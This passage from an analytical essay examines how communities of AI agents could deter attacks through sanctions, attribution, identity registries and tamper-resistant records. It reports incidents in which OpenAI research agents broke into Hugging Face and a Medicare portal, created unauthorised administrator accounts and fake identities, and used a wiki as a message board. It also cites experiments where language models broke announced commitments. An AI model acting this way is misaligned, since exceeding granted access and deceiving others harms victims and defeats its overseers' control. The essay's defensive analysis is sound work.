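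Machines can apply graduated sanctions automatically. Harré gives the example of financial markets, where circuit breakers and position limits restrict a trading algorithm once it passes a set level of risk. Someone still has to pay for the system, and Harré lists the costs of monitoring behaviour, enforcing penalties, coordinating participants and updating the rules. Peer retaliation needs no central budget, but the agents that retaliate bear the burden themselves.

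### An offender too strong or too useful to exclude

In the participation illustration, all offenders were equally easy to punish. If an attacker is better defended and each participant can impose a loss of only 1, deterrence takes 13 participants instead of 7. It also takes 13 if each participant can still impose a loss of 2 but the attack gains 20. A community of 10 is too small to deter either attack.

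A strong offender can also hit back at its punishers, which experimenters call counter-punishment. If it inflicts a loss of 3 on every agent that joins the sanction, each of them loses 4 instead of 1, and the penalty for failing to join has to exceed 5 instead of 1.25. The experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues can't show how language models would respond to this danger, because it gave the agents new labels every round. A punished agent couldn't tell later which of the others had punished it.

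The offender only needs to keep some of the agents that could punish it from doing so. If seven out of ten must take part, it is safe as long as four stay out. It could offer those four better terms of trade, or never attack them. Krasnow and colleagues' results suggest this might work on people, since those whom the offender had treated well did little about how it treated someone else.

An offender's usefulness protects it in much the same way. A trader in Ng and Shen's market that gave up its only supplier of a good would lose at least 2 points a round for as long as the exclusion lasted. An excluded supplier could also offer a discount to the first customer that came back. Exclusion can fail even when it is more profitable than dealing with the offender. In every version of the experiment by Hajikhameneh and Rubin, investors still dealt with marked partners in 15 to 42 per cent of cases,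 although they could expect less than 8 francs from doing so and would have received 10 by refusing.

A community can prepare for this by keeping several suppliers of anything important, or by collecting larger deposits from stronger agents before anyone depends on them. Withdrawing one dangerous permission may also be enough, since a useful agent can still supply data after losing the right to delete other agents' files.

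### Sanctions as cover for an attack

Seven agents that can punish an offender together can also rob an innocent agent by falsely accusing it. If each spends 1 to collect a fine of 2 and keeps the money, each gains 1 and the victim loses 14. A coalition can also benefit by excluding other agents from a shared resource. If ten agents share a server equally and seven of them expel the other three, each of the seven raises its share from 10 per cent to about 14.

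Giving the money taken from a sanctioned agent to the alleged victim creates a reason to invent attacks. Destroying the money removes the profit, but a coalition could still use false charges to weaken a rival before it grew stronger. The community can treat an unfounded sanction as a first strike, but the agents outside the coalition would then have to punish a majority that has just shown it can act together.

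People sometimes punish those who have done nothing wrong. Krasnow and colleagues found that a minority of third parties paid to punish dividers who had given away half the money or more. Some of these choices may have been careless, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter have documented such "antisocial punishment" in other games. Groups can also attack a lone target for no material gain, as most teams did in the button game of Mifune and colleagues.

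A community can make the abuse harder by requiring punishers to cite an entry in a record they don't control, fixing the size of each penalty in advance, and letting the accused answer before any irreversible step. A host that suspends an agent's permissions for a day can restore them if the charge turns out to be false, whereas a deleted agent may be gone for good. None of these rules helps if the coalition controls the host.

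### Striking because a sanction is coming anyway

A sanction deters only an agent that can still avoid it. If the community already plans to impose the maximum penalty on an agent, guilty or not, that agent loses nothing more by attacking. Hajikhameneh and Rubin's marked partners were in a similar position, because the mark was permanent and further cheating couldn't make it worse.

| Partner's record | Share of partners who split the money, across the eight versions |
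|---|---|
| Clean | 59% to 94% |
| Marked | 19% to 40% |

The gap probably overstates the effect of having nothing left to lose. Most marked partners had cheated before, so they were more likely to keep the money even without the mark. An experiment that marked some players at random would separate the two causes.

The danger is greater when the sanction is a counterattack. An agent that expects one has a motive to attack its punishers out of fear, and it can also gain by disabling some of them. With seven participants, the attacker in the illustration expects to lose 11.2. If it can first disable one of them without losing anything itself, the expected loss falls to 9.6 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A falsely accused agent could reason similarly and strike its accusers, and the strike would then look like proof that the accusation was true.

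Warning an agent before sanctioning it lets it contest the charge, but also gives it time to strike if it is dangerous. A host can reduce both the risk of a strike and the risk of punishing an innocent agent by immediately suspending the agent's power to harm others and judging the case afterwards. The suspension has to take effect before the agent learns of it, and the agent needs to trust that the host will lift it if the charge fails.

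An offender also needs to have something left to lose. Excluding it for a fixed period gives it a reason to stay peaceful, as long as another attack would extend the exclusion. A community that permanently expels agents for minor offences loses this way of deterring them. Permanent expulsion is safe only if the community also removes the offender's means of attack.

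## Tying an attack to a lasting identity

A sanction deters an attacker only if the community can tell who attacked. Attribution means establishing which agent carried out an attack, and for whom. Even correct attribution achieves little if the attacker can return under a new name.

### How far to trust an accusation

Suppose agent B's files disappear, and any one of twenty other agents could have deleted them. A detector then examines the logs. It names the true attacker 80 per cent of the time and wrongly names any given innocent agent 5 per cent of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the twenty agents, each has a prior probability of guilt of 5 per cent, meaning its probability before the detector gives a result. If the detector names agent A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is guilty as

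(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46.

So A is more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the detector usually flags the attacker. There are nineteen innocent agents for every guilty one, and the detector flags an average of 0.8 guilty agents and 0.95 innocent ones per attack.

If the community counterattacked every agent that the detector named, more than half of its counterattacks would be first strikes on innocent agents.

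Reducing wrong accusations does much more to solve this problem than catching more attackers, which helps little, as the table shows for a prior of 5 per cent.

| Detector | Names the attacker | Names a given innocent agent | Named agent is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Catches every attacker | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| Half as many wrong accusations | 80% | 2.5% | 63% |
| A tenth as many | 80% | 0.5% | 89% |

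If a second detector of the original quality also identified A, the probability would rise to 93 per cent, provided the two detectors' errors were independent. Two detectors that read the same forged log would make the same error.

The probability of guilt also depends on the prior, which a record of past conduct can change. If A's clean record lowers its prior to 1 per cent, an accusation leaves it only 14 per cent likely to be guilty. If a bad record raises the prior to 20 per cent, the same accusation makes guilt 80 per cent likely. Accurate records therefore improve attribution on average, but they also make it easier for an agent with a good record to attack without being blamed.

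### When better detection strengthens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how attribution errors affect deterrence between states in cyberspace. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees a signal, representing everything it knows about the origin of a possible attack, and decides whom to punish.

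The defender can make three kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported a suspected Russian intrusion that turned out to be a simulation by hired testers. It can fail to detect an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage for centrifuge failures that the Stuxnet worm had caused. Or it can misidentify the attacker. In 1998, the US Defense Department initially blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

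Let the loss from being punished be 1. An agent then attacks if its gain exceeds how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. If the defender punishes after 80 per cent of the agent's attacks and after 5 per cent of peaceful periods, attacking raises that chance by 75 percentage points, so the agent attacks only for a gain above 0.75. More false alarms would shrink that increase and weaken deterrence.

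The defender gains y from punishing a guilty agent and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes only when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. When y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure, and the original detector's 46 per cent is not enough.

These two rules link otherwise unrelated attackers. In the example with twenty suspects, suppose one agent's notoriety raises its prior to 43 per cent and lowers the other nineteen to 3 per cent each. If the detector names one of the nineteen, its probability of guilt is now 33 per cent instead of 46. The defender punishes it less readily, so it has more reason to attack. A community that watches only its most dangerous member therefore makes it safer for the others to attack. Baliga and his co-authors show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before.

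They also compare different improvements in the defender's information.

| Change | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying who made them | Strengthens | The attacker runs a greater risk and nobody else becomes a suspect |
| Missing attacks that the defender would have detected but not punished | Strengthens | Unclear cases no longer cast doubt on clear ones |
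| Raising fewer false alarms | Strengthens | Each alarm is more convincing |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification unchanged | Strengthens | Real attacks make up more of the alarms |
| Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute | Can weaken | The new cases blur the evidence against others |
| Refining evidence that already leads to punishment | Can weaken | Evidence without the new proof looks weaker |

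One of their examples shows how extra detection can backfire. A defender that must be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it punishes faces two potential attackers, X and Y. X's attacks either go unnoticed or leave a trace typical of X. Y's attacks can go unnoticed, leave Y's own trace, or leave one that looks like X's. The defender punishes whichever attacker the trace points to, which deters the less valuable attacks. X attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Y at 50 per cent.

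The defender then improves its detector so that it catches every attack by X, but the newly caught ones look like Y's. Evidence pointing to Y is now weak, so the defender stops punishing Y, and Y attacks whenever it can. Because some of Y's attacks look like X's, the defender is no longer sure enough to punish X either, so X also attacks whenever it can.

Conclusive proof can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the only attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose if punished. The defender notices three attacks in four and has a false alarm in a quarter of peaceful periods, and the attacker strikes at 25 per cent of its opportunities. The defender then learns to find conclusive proof of one attack in four. An alarm without proof now looks more like a false alarm, so the defender punishes it less often. The attack rate rises to 33 per cent, because a one in four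 chance of being proved guilty and punished doesn't outweigh a gain worth a third of the punishment.

A server operator could avoid part of this problem by announcing its policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that all attackers attack less when the defender can commit to a policy, although under the best policy the defender may punish less after very ambiguous signals. The defender also punishes agents more if they are easy to identify or close to being deterred, and these may not be the most aggressive agents.

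In the model, adding a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may use the mild option in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. This is an argument against relying only on short suspensions. However, attackers in the model act only for gain. A reversible suspension may still be the better choice where agents also strike out of fear.

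Attackers can also plant evidence against someone else in a false-flag operation. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, an agent is a more attractive target for imitation if it is aggressive, easy to detect or easy to identify. So an agent with a bad record may have attacks it did not make added to that record, and a distinctive signature makes framing it more worthwhile.

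### How long attribution took in two cases

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was running for its own research. The victims were organisations rather than competing agents, so the cases offer little evidence about deterrence, but they show how hard it can be to establish who is responsible.

In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but it didn't know which model the system used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from emails and text messages released to the Australian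 parliament.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Victim learned of the attack | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI connected it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned who was responsible | 21 July | Late September |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had to find out who was behind it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about its own agents but did not connect it to the intrusion. On 20 July, the companies compared their findings and discovered the link: the same stolen credentials and the same outside account appeared in both investigations. iTnews' *Its AI agent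 spent days hacking a company* reports that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not detect the access itself. It learned of the access from an OpenAI email, and then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the access in the United States. OpenAI had recorded the incident at least 29 days before it sent the email. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, says it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

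A delay like this weakens any penalty. If an agent values each day 1 per cent less than the one before, a penalty due in 7 days matters 93 per cent as much to it as an immediate one, but a penalty due in 84 days matters only 43 per cent as much. An agent that exists for a single task will usually have stopped running long before the 84 days are up.

Both attributions also depended on cooperation from the organisation that ran the attacking agents. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of agent runs. By the time of the inquiry, it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over US$500,000 a day on the review. An operator that had ordered an attack would have no reason to do any of this. These cases are also a biased sample, because the table above can include only attacks that were traced.

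The names in a log may also mislead. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the service the agents used, so investigators couldn't tell from the credential alone which agent had acted. Outside OpenAI, the agents used other people's credentials, and an investigator who trusted those would have blamed their owners. Fortune (2026) describes a third case, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Such a name proves little, because anyone can choose it. The researchers who studied the wiki had somewhat better evidence of OpenAI's involvement, since the activity stopped abruptly after visits connected to OpenAI's web addresses.

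### Dropping a bad name

An identified attacker can try whitewashing, which means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (2001), which looked at the early internet, where new names were almost free. If everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can attack, discard its name and lose nothing. Substantial cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until the newcomers have earned a good reputation.

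To see how long this has to last, suppose a first strike gains 5 at once. The attacker returns in the next period under a new name, and every newcomer loses 1 per period compared with an established agent. With δ at 0.9, the present value of T periods of poor treatment is

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^T = 9 × (1 − 0.9^T).

A newcomer penalty lasting seven periods totals 4.70, which is too little to deter the strike. Eight periods total 5.13, so the penalty must last eight periods. If the strike gained 8, the penalty would have to last 21 periods, and no penalty, however long, would deter a strike that gained 9 or more. With δ at 0.8, the total can never exceed 4, so even a permanent penalty wouldn't deter the original strike.

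Honest newcomers pay the same dues. If peace is worth 1 per period, as in the earlier games, they get nothing from it for their first eight periods. If δ is 0.9 because one agent in ten disappears each period and a new one takes its place, 57 per cent of agents are in their first eight periods at any time. Most agents would then be paying dues to deter whitewashing, even if nobody ever attacked.

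Friedman and Resnick conclude that there will always be some social cost as long as players can choose whether their reputation follows them. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on their paper, calls the distrust of newcomers inefficient and presents two alternatives, payments for identifiers and identifier commitments.

An entry fee above 5 would deter the strike in the example and allow the community to trust newcomers immediately. The community can also spend the fee, so it isn't wasted. But it excludes honest agents whose operators can't afford it. A refundable deposit has the same drawback, but honest agents get it back.

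A commitment to one identifier avoids both dues and fees. Each party gets a single free identifier that it can't replace, so an attacker that ruins its reputation can't start over under another. Someone has to check that a party asking for an identifier doesn't already have one, which is hard when the party is a program that anyone can copy.

Dues are also poorly suited to short-lived agents. An agent that runs for three periods never finishes an eight-period probation, so it has no good reputation to look forward to or protect. Dues could work only if they counted towards the reputation of something longer-lived, such as the firm that runs the agent.

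### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once and presents them as independent agents. Unlike an agent that whitewashes by replacing a ruined identity, a Sybil attacker has other identities ready before it strikes. It can also use them together, for example to praise one another or accuse a rival.

Waiting periods are a poor defence. If newcomers earn trust by existing for eight periods, a party can register fifty names, leave them idle and end up with fifty trusted identities. To prevent this, the dues must make a party give up something of value for each name. In the earlier example, preparing one spare name would then use up at least as much as the strike gained.

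Extra names also divide suspicion among them. Suppose the community thinks an operator is 50 per cent likely to be behind an attack. If the operator has one name and the original detector flags it, that probability rises to 94 per cent. If the operator has ten names that look unrelated, each has a prior of 5 per cent, and a name that the detector flags is only 46 per cent likely to be the one behind the attack. A defender that must be 75 per cent sure before punishing would punish only in the first case.

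With collective sanctions, the opposite danger is that one operator could use several names to punish others. In the earlier illustration, seven agents had to take part before a sanction could deter anyone. An operator with seven names could reach that number alone and expel an innocent competitor, and the expulsion would look like a community decision. The community could prevent this by counting operators instead of names, if it could tell which names belonged to the same operator.

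AI agents can create extra identities without a human's help. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that an agent created fake online identities during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When responding to the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on its internal systems. Neither case involved a reputation system, but a registry that gave every new account a fresh record would have given one to each of these accounts.

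### What should carry the reputation

A human attacker has one body and usually one legal name. A record of an AI agent's attack could belong to the running instance, the model it uses, the operator that deployed it, or the developer that trained the model. For example, a delivery firm might run a hundred instances of a model that another company developed, and a rival delivery firm might run the same model.

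| Carrier | If someone copies the agent | If the model changes | If rivals use the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Copies need a rule for sharing the record | The old record may not predict new behaviour | Each rival's agents keep their own records |
| Model | All copies share one record | A new version may start with a clean record | Attacker and victim share a record |
| Operator | One record covers every copy it runs | The record continues | Each rival has its own record |
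| Developer | One record covers every copy of its models | The record continues | Attacker and victim share a record |

Attributing an attack to an instance is the most precise option, because the instance carried it out, but a penalty attached only to that instance is a weak deterrent. Suppose an operator makes a hundred copies of an instance with a clean record, and each copy inherits that record but is then judged separately. The operator can use one copy to strike, gain 5 and still have 99 clean copies. If all the copies share one record instead, a mark that takes 0.1 from each makes the operator lose 10 in total. That loss exceeds the gain, so it deters the strike, provided the agents act in the operator's interest.

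If a record is kept for each model and two rivals use the same model, an attack by the delivery firm's agent on the competitor's agent gives both agents a bad record. Refusing to deal with that model would punish the attacker, but also the victim and every other firm that used the model peacefully.

The model also determines only part of an agent's behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the evaluation in question. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one evaluation, but it suggests that a model's record in one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

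Updates raise the question of whether a new version should inherit an earlier model's record. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator access to a system inside OpenAI, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says that model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next release, but is distinct because it had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If Astra inherited the record, people might distrust it for another model's conduct, but a developer could whitewash a bad record by releasing an update if new versions always started clean. A compromise would carry the old record forward at first and reduce its weight as evidence about the new version accumulated.

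The operator seems the best default identity to tie an attack to. It sets the agent's task and permissions, still exists after deleting an instance or changing models, and can pay a deposit. Rival operators also have separate records. The main weakness is that a dishonest operator can whitewash its record by creating a new company, though this usually takes more time and money than opening an account.

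Developers should still carry some responsibility, because a fault in training can affect every operator that uses the model. But a developer may have no control over a model whose weights anyone can download and run. Hugging Face used such a model, made by another company, to analyse the attack on its systems. If someone had used that model for an attack, a penalty on its developer would have punished a company that couldn't have stopped it. The OpenAI incidents don't help decide whether to penalise the operator or the developer, because OpenAI was both.

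### How a penalty on a company could reach an agent

Because an agent doesn't pay its operator's fines, a penalty on the operator affects the agent's choices only if the operator changes the agent, or if the agent already counts the operator's losses in its decisions.

A company can act quickly by withdrawing an agent's permissions, changing its instructions or stopping it. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down the reported workloads of the model family that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, and that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Retraining takes longer but can change how later agents respond to opportunities that nobody foresaw.

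A company has more incentive to prevent attacks by its AI agents when investigators can trace those attacks to it. Suppose its agents would make ten attacks a year, each traced attack costs the company 50, and investigators trace half of them. The company expects to lose 250 a year. A safeguard that prevents nine attacks in ten would save it 225 a year, so it should buy the safeguard if the annual price is lower than that. If investigators trace only one attack in ten, the safeguard saves 45 a year, and the company may not buy it.

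An agent might also hold back on its own if its goal includes its operator's interests and it knows about the penalty. It would also have to foresee that investigators could trace the attack to the operator. Most experiments described so far can't show whether language models hold back for this reason, because the agent that attacked or cheated was also the one that gained or lost points. A test could keep the payoffs the same and vary only whether the penalty fell on the agent or on the firm it worked for.

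Penalties on companies have a side effect on reporting, as the Medicare case suggests. Suppose a company that reports an attack loses R, while one that conceals it loses U if someone finds out, which happens with probability r. A company that cares only about money reports when

R < r × U.

If victims would discover one attack in ten on their own and the penalty for a reported attack (R) is 10, the penalty for an unreported one (U) must exceed 100 for the company to do better by reporting. If the penalty is the same either way, the company does better by staying silent, and it may also stop looking for attacks. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Such a rule would add to U, but its penalty must be large enough to offset the low chance that anyone discovers a concealed attack.

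### Identifiers and registries

Several proposals would give agents names that others can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as whether the system has a safety certification. After an incident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact. The identifier would help most with establishing who ran the agent. However, the information linked to it could be false, and an operator planning an attack could leave the identifier out. The scheme therefore needs hosts that refuse access to agents without one.

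ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, is closer to a reputation system. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from those who have dealt with them, and independent checks of their work. The blockchain can prove who controls a registered name, and different platforms can read the same feedback. But the proposal acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations. An attacker could also buy a name with a good record, because an identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and could register a new name after ruining that one.

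Official standards work has started with the needs of organisations that run their own agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to software and AI agents, and asked for comments. Its topics include how to identify an agent, limit what it may do and trace its actions. Solving these problems would help an operator identify which of its agents had attacked. A victim elsewhere would benefit less, because it would still depend on the operator to share what it knew.

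| Scheme | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for instances | Which instance a party is dealing with and what its deployer has stated about it | Whether the statements are true, and what happens to agents without an identifier |
| ERC-8004 | Who controls a registered name and what feedback it has received | Whether names belong to one party, and whether the owner has changed |
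| Identity standards inside an organisation | Which of its agents had permission and acted | Whether outsiders ever learn the answer |

All three rely on credentials in some form, and a credential proves only that someone holds it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents held other users' credentials. A host can reduce this risk by giving each instance its own credential, limiting it to one task and making it expire quickly. OpenAI took a step in this direction in early July by removing the shared credential from new research workloads.

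In the twenty-agent example, a host that linked every action to an individual credential might cut wrong accusations from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The probability that a named agent was guilty would then be 89 per cent, which is enough for the defender that requires 75 per cent. The host could also record the operator behind each credential and hold one deposit per operator, so that deleting an instance or renaming a model wouldn't clear the record. Someone would still have to check whether two operators were the same company.

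## Memory, erased records and false reports

A community that has traced an attack to its operator also has to keep the evidence. The attacker may delete the log entry, the victim may forget the attack or be unable to report it, and a rival may report an attack that never happened.

### What an agent remembers and what others can look up

A language-model agent can remember past dealings in several ways. Its context window, the text the model can process at once, may include a log of recent encounters. The agent can also save notes to a file, and a search program can retrieve old notes into the context window. This private memory affects what the agent does, but other agents can't read it. Future partners can consult a shared record, such as a host's log.

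Private memory is what makes retaliation possible between two agents that keep meeting. Suppose B forgets any given attack with probability f, because the log has outgrown its context window or the search has missed the note. If B remembers the attack, it stays hostile permanently. If it forgets, the peace continues. A then holds back only if

δ ≥ g / (1 + g − f).

With g at 0.5, the threshold is one third if B never forgets an attack and about 0.71 if it forgets four in five. The threshold is also about 0.71 for a strike that disables its victim four times in five and leaves the attacker as well off as under peace, because A escapes retaliation equally often in both cases.

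When partners change, agents have to rely on a shared record instead of their own memories, and that record needs more detail. Suppose B deletes C's files at 10:00, and C responds at 10:05 by revoking B's access.

| Missing from the record | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Who acted | Later partners know of an attack but can't tell whom to avoid |
| What each agent did | Deleting files and revoking access look equally serious |
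| The order of events | Either agent could have struck first |
| What C was responding to | C's response looks like a separate, unprovoked attack |

First-order records omit the last item by design. Private memory can omit it too, but must keep the order in which the acts occurred. If B and C each remember only the other's latest hostile act, both can believe they are retaliating, and the feud has no obvious end.

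An accurate record can also fail to deter attacks if it tracks the wrong behaviour. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini build up industry and arms, attack weaker neighbours to take their industry, and announce whom they would attack next. In some runs, agents could see how truthful each neighbour's past announcements had been. A common resource ran out and everybody lost in 13 per cent of runs without this record and in none with it, but the number of attacks barely changed. An agent that announced an attack and then carried it out had a perfect record, so the record gave agents little reason to attack less.

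In an earlier set of runs, Bhandary and colleagues let agents see how much industry and how many arms their neighbours had. Attacks almost tripled, probably because agents could tell which neighbours they could beat. Information about strength therefore can't replace a record of how agents have behaved.

### When agents can erase their own entries

An agent that drops its name to escape a bad record also loses its good entries. Erasing a single bad entry is more attractive, because the agent keeps the entries that make it look peaceful. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) examines how cooperation changes when agents can erase entries this way.

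As in Clark and colleagues' model, agents meet at random and see their partners' records. But after each encounter, an agent can keep the new entry in its record or erase it. Partners can't see how old an agent is, how many encounters it has had or when any entry was made.

An agent can therefore attack, erase the entry and carry on with its previous record. Since it adds an entry only when that helps, its prospects never get worse on average. The community can't punish the agent and can only reward restraint by treating it better later, up to some limit.

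For example, if g is 0.5, l is 3 and δ is 0.9, an agent gives up at least 0.5 each time it holds back, so each act of restraint must raise the value of its future by at least 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The value of its future can't be below 0, which it can secure by always attacking, or above 15, which it would get by attacking a peaceful partner in every period. Only 27 increases of 0.56 fit in that range, so an agent can hold back in at most 27 encounters on average, however long it lives.

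| Expected lifespan, in periods | Highest possible share of encounters in which the agent holds back |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.27% |

Agents with the best records have the most reason to attack, because another good entry would gain them almost nothing and they can erase bad ones. Cooperation therefore nearly vanishes in a long-lived population. If young agents often refrain from attacking, the population fills up with agents with good records, who then have reason to attack, and if young agents rarely refrain, there was little cooperation to begin with.

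This result depends on why agents discount the future. Pei treats δ as the product of an agent's patience and its chance of surviving to the next period. An agent that expects to last 10,000 periods and still has a δ of 0.9 must be impatient. If the risk of disappearing were its only reason to discount, the limit of 27 would rise along with its lifespan and stop mattering. But long-lived, impatient agents seem plausible, since a firm that cares mainly about this quarter's results might run an agent under the same name for years.

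Pei proves that, for any given g and l, average restraint stays below a fixed level short of 100 per cent, however patient the agents are and however long they live.

### Why erasure does most damage when l exceeds g

Honest first-order records can sustain cooperation only if l exceeds g, as explained earlier. When records can be erased, the same condition rules cooperation out. Pei shows that if g is no greater than l, agents never cooperate, whatever their lifespan or patience, in equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. The June 2024 version of the proof requires first-order records.

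In this argument, a veteran whose record already earns it the best treatment available attacks everyone and erases the entries. Its record is worth having only if some partners hold back more often with the veteran than with a newcomer. A partner loses l by holding back against the veteran, because the veteran is sure to attack. It loses less than l on average by holding back against a newcomer that is sometimes peaceful, as long as g is below l. A partner willing to hold back with the veteran is therefore at least as willing to hold back with the newcomer. The veteran gets no better treatment, so nobody has a reason to build up a good record.

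If g exceeds l, some cooperation can survive. Pei's example divides agents into juniors, which have never held back, and seniors, which have done so at least once. Seniors attack everyone. Juniors hold back with seniors, and sometimes with each other, because they want to become seniors and attack juniors that hold back. This works only at intermediate lifespans. Agents that disappear too soon don't care about becoming seniors, and if agents live too long, there are too few juniors left to exploit.

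| Payoffs | First-order records that nobody can erase | First-order records that agents can erase |
|---|---|---|
| l exceeds g | Can support restraint, within the limits set out earlier | No restraint |
| g exceeds l | No restraint in strict equilibria | Some restraint at intermediate lifespans |

The columns use different standards, so the bottom row doesn't mean that erasure helps. The arrangement of juniors and seniors is also an equilibrium when nobody can erase records, but it isn't a strict one, because juniors are indifferent about how they treat each other.

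Erasure is therefore most harmful in just the situation where a simple record of attacks looked most promising.

These results assume that an agent loses little or nothing by erasing an entry, and that attacking is the better choice whatever the partner does. The negative results hold whether or not agents can also invent good entries. In the assurance game, where g is negative, agents that trust each other keep the peace without any record. Erasure would still do harm there, because a clean record would no longer reassure an agent that fears an attack.

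The results also fail if erasing leaves a trace. If a record shows how many encounters an agent has had, the community can treat every missing entry as an attack. Dates help too if old entries expire, because an agent then has to keep earning new ones. Pei suggests that a review site could show only the average rating from the last six months. Showing only the latest ten ratings wouldn't work, because a seller with ten good ones could erase every later one.

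### Removing part of an agent's history

Pei's agents know exactly what their own records contain and what follows from them. Language models respond to the text they are given, and someone could tamper with it. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested the effect of such tampering on GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers left the history alone, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds. The 3,840 "match records" are single decisions, 960 for each version of the history.

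| What happened to the history | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 |
| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing evidence of defection makes the collapse of cooperation worse. But cooperation fell about as much in their control group, where nobody altered the history, which weakens this claim.

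Half of the agents never saw any history, so there was nothing to erase. Among those that did, cooperation fell by 10.0 points in the control group and by less in all three altered versions. It fell least, by 4.2 points, where the defections had been removed. Most of the decline seems to come from the first round, when all of these agents cooperated because they hadn't yet met a defection. Without that round, their cooperation averaged about 10 per cent before the change and 9 per cent after it.

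I think the experiment shows that gaining a history greatly affects agents' behavior, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing one. After seeing a single defection, agents with a full history went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating. Cutting the history to a few rounds was unlikely to reverse this, because the opponent had defected in every one of those rounds and kept defecting.

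Some agents wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their prompts after the history changed. When the researchers removed the defections from the history, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents with reflections and by 0.8 among those without. In the control group, the corresponding figures were 7.8 and 2.9, a smaller gap. An agent's notes may preserve a judgement after the evidence for it has gone. A better test would make the opponent peaceful when the history changes and compare how quickly agents with and without notes make peace.

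### Broken announcements and withheld information

Many records depend on what agents tell each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models do what they say they will. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do.

How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7 per cent of the time in a game where five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. It did so 15.3 per cent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already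 described the deviation in their private plans in more than 90 per cent of cases. The models wrote these plans on request, and the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

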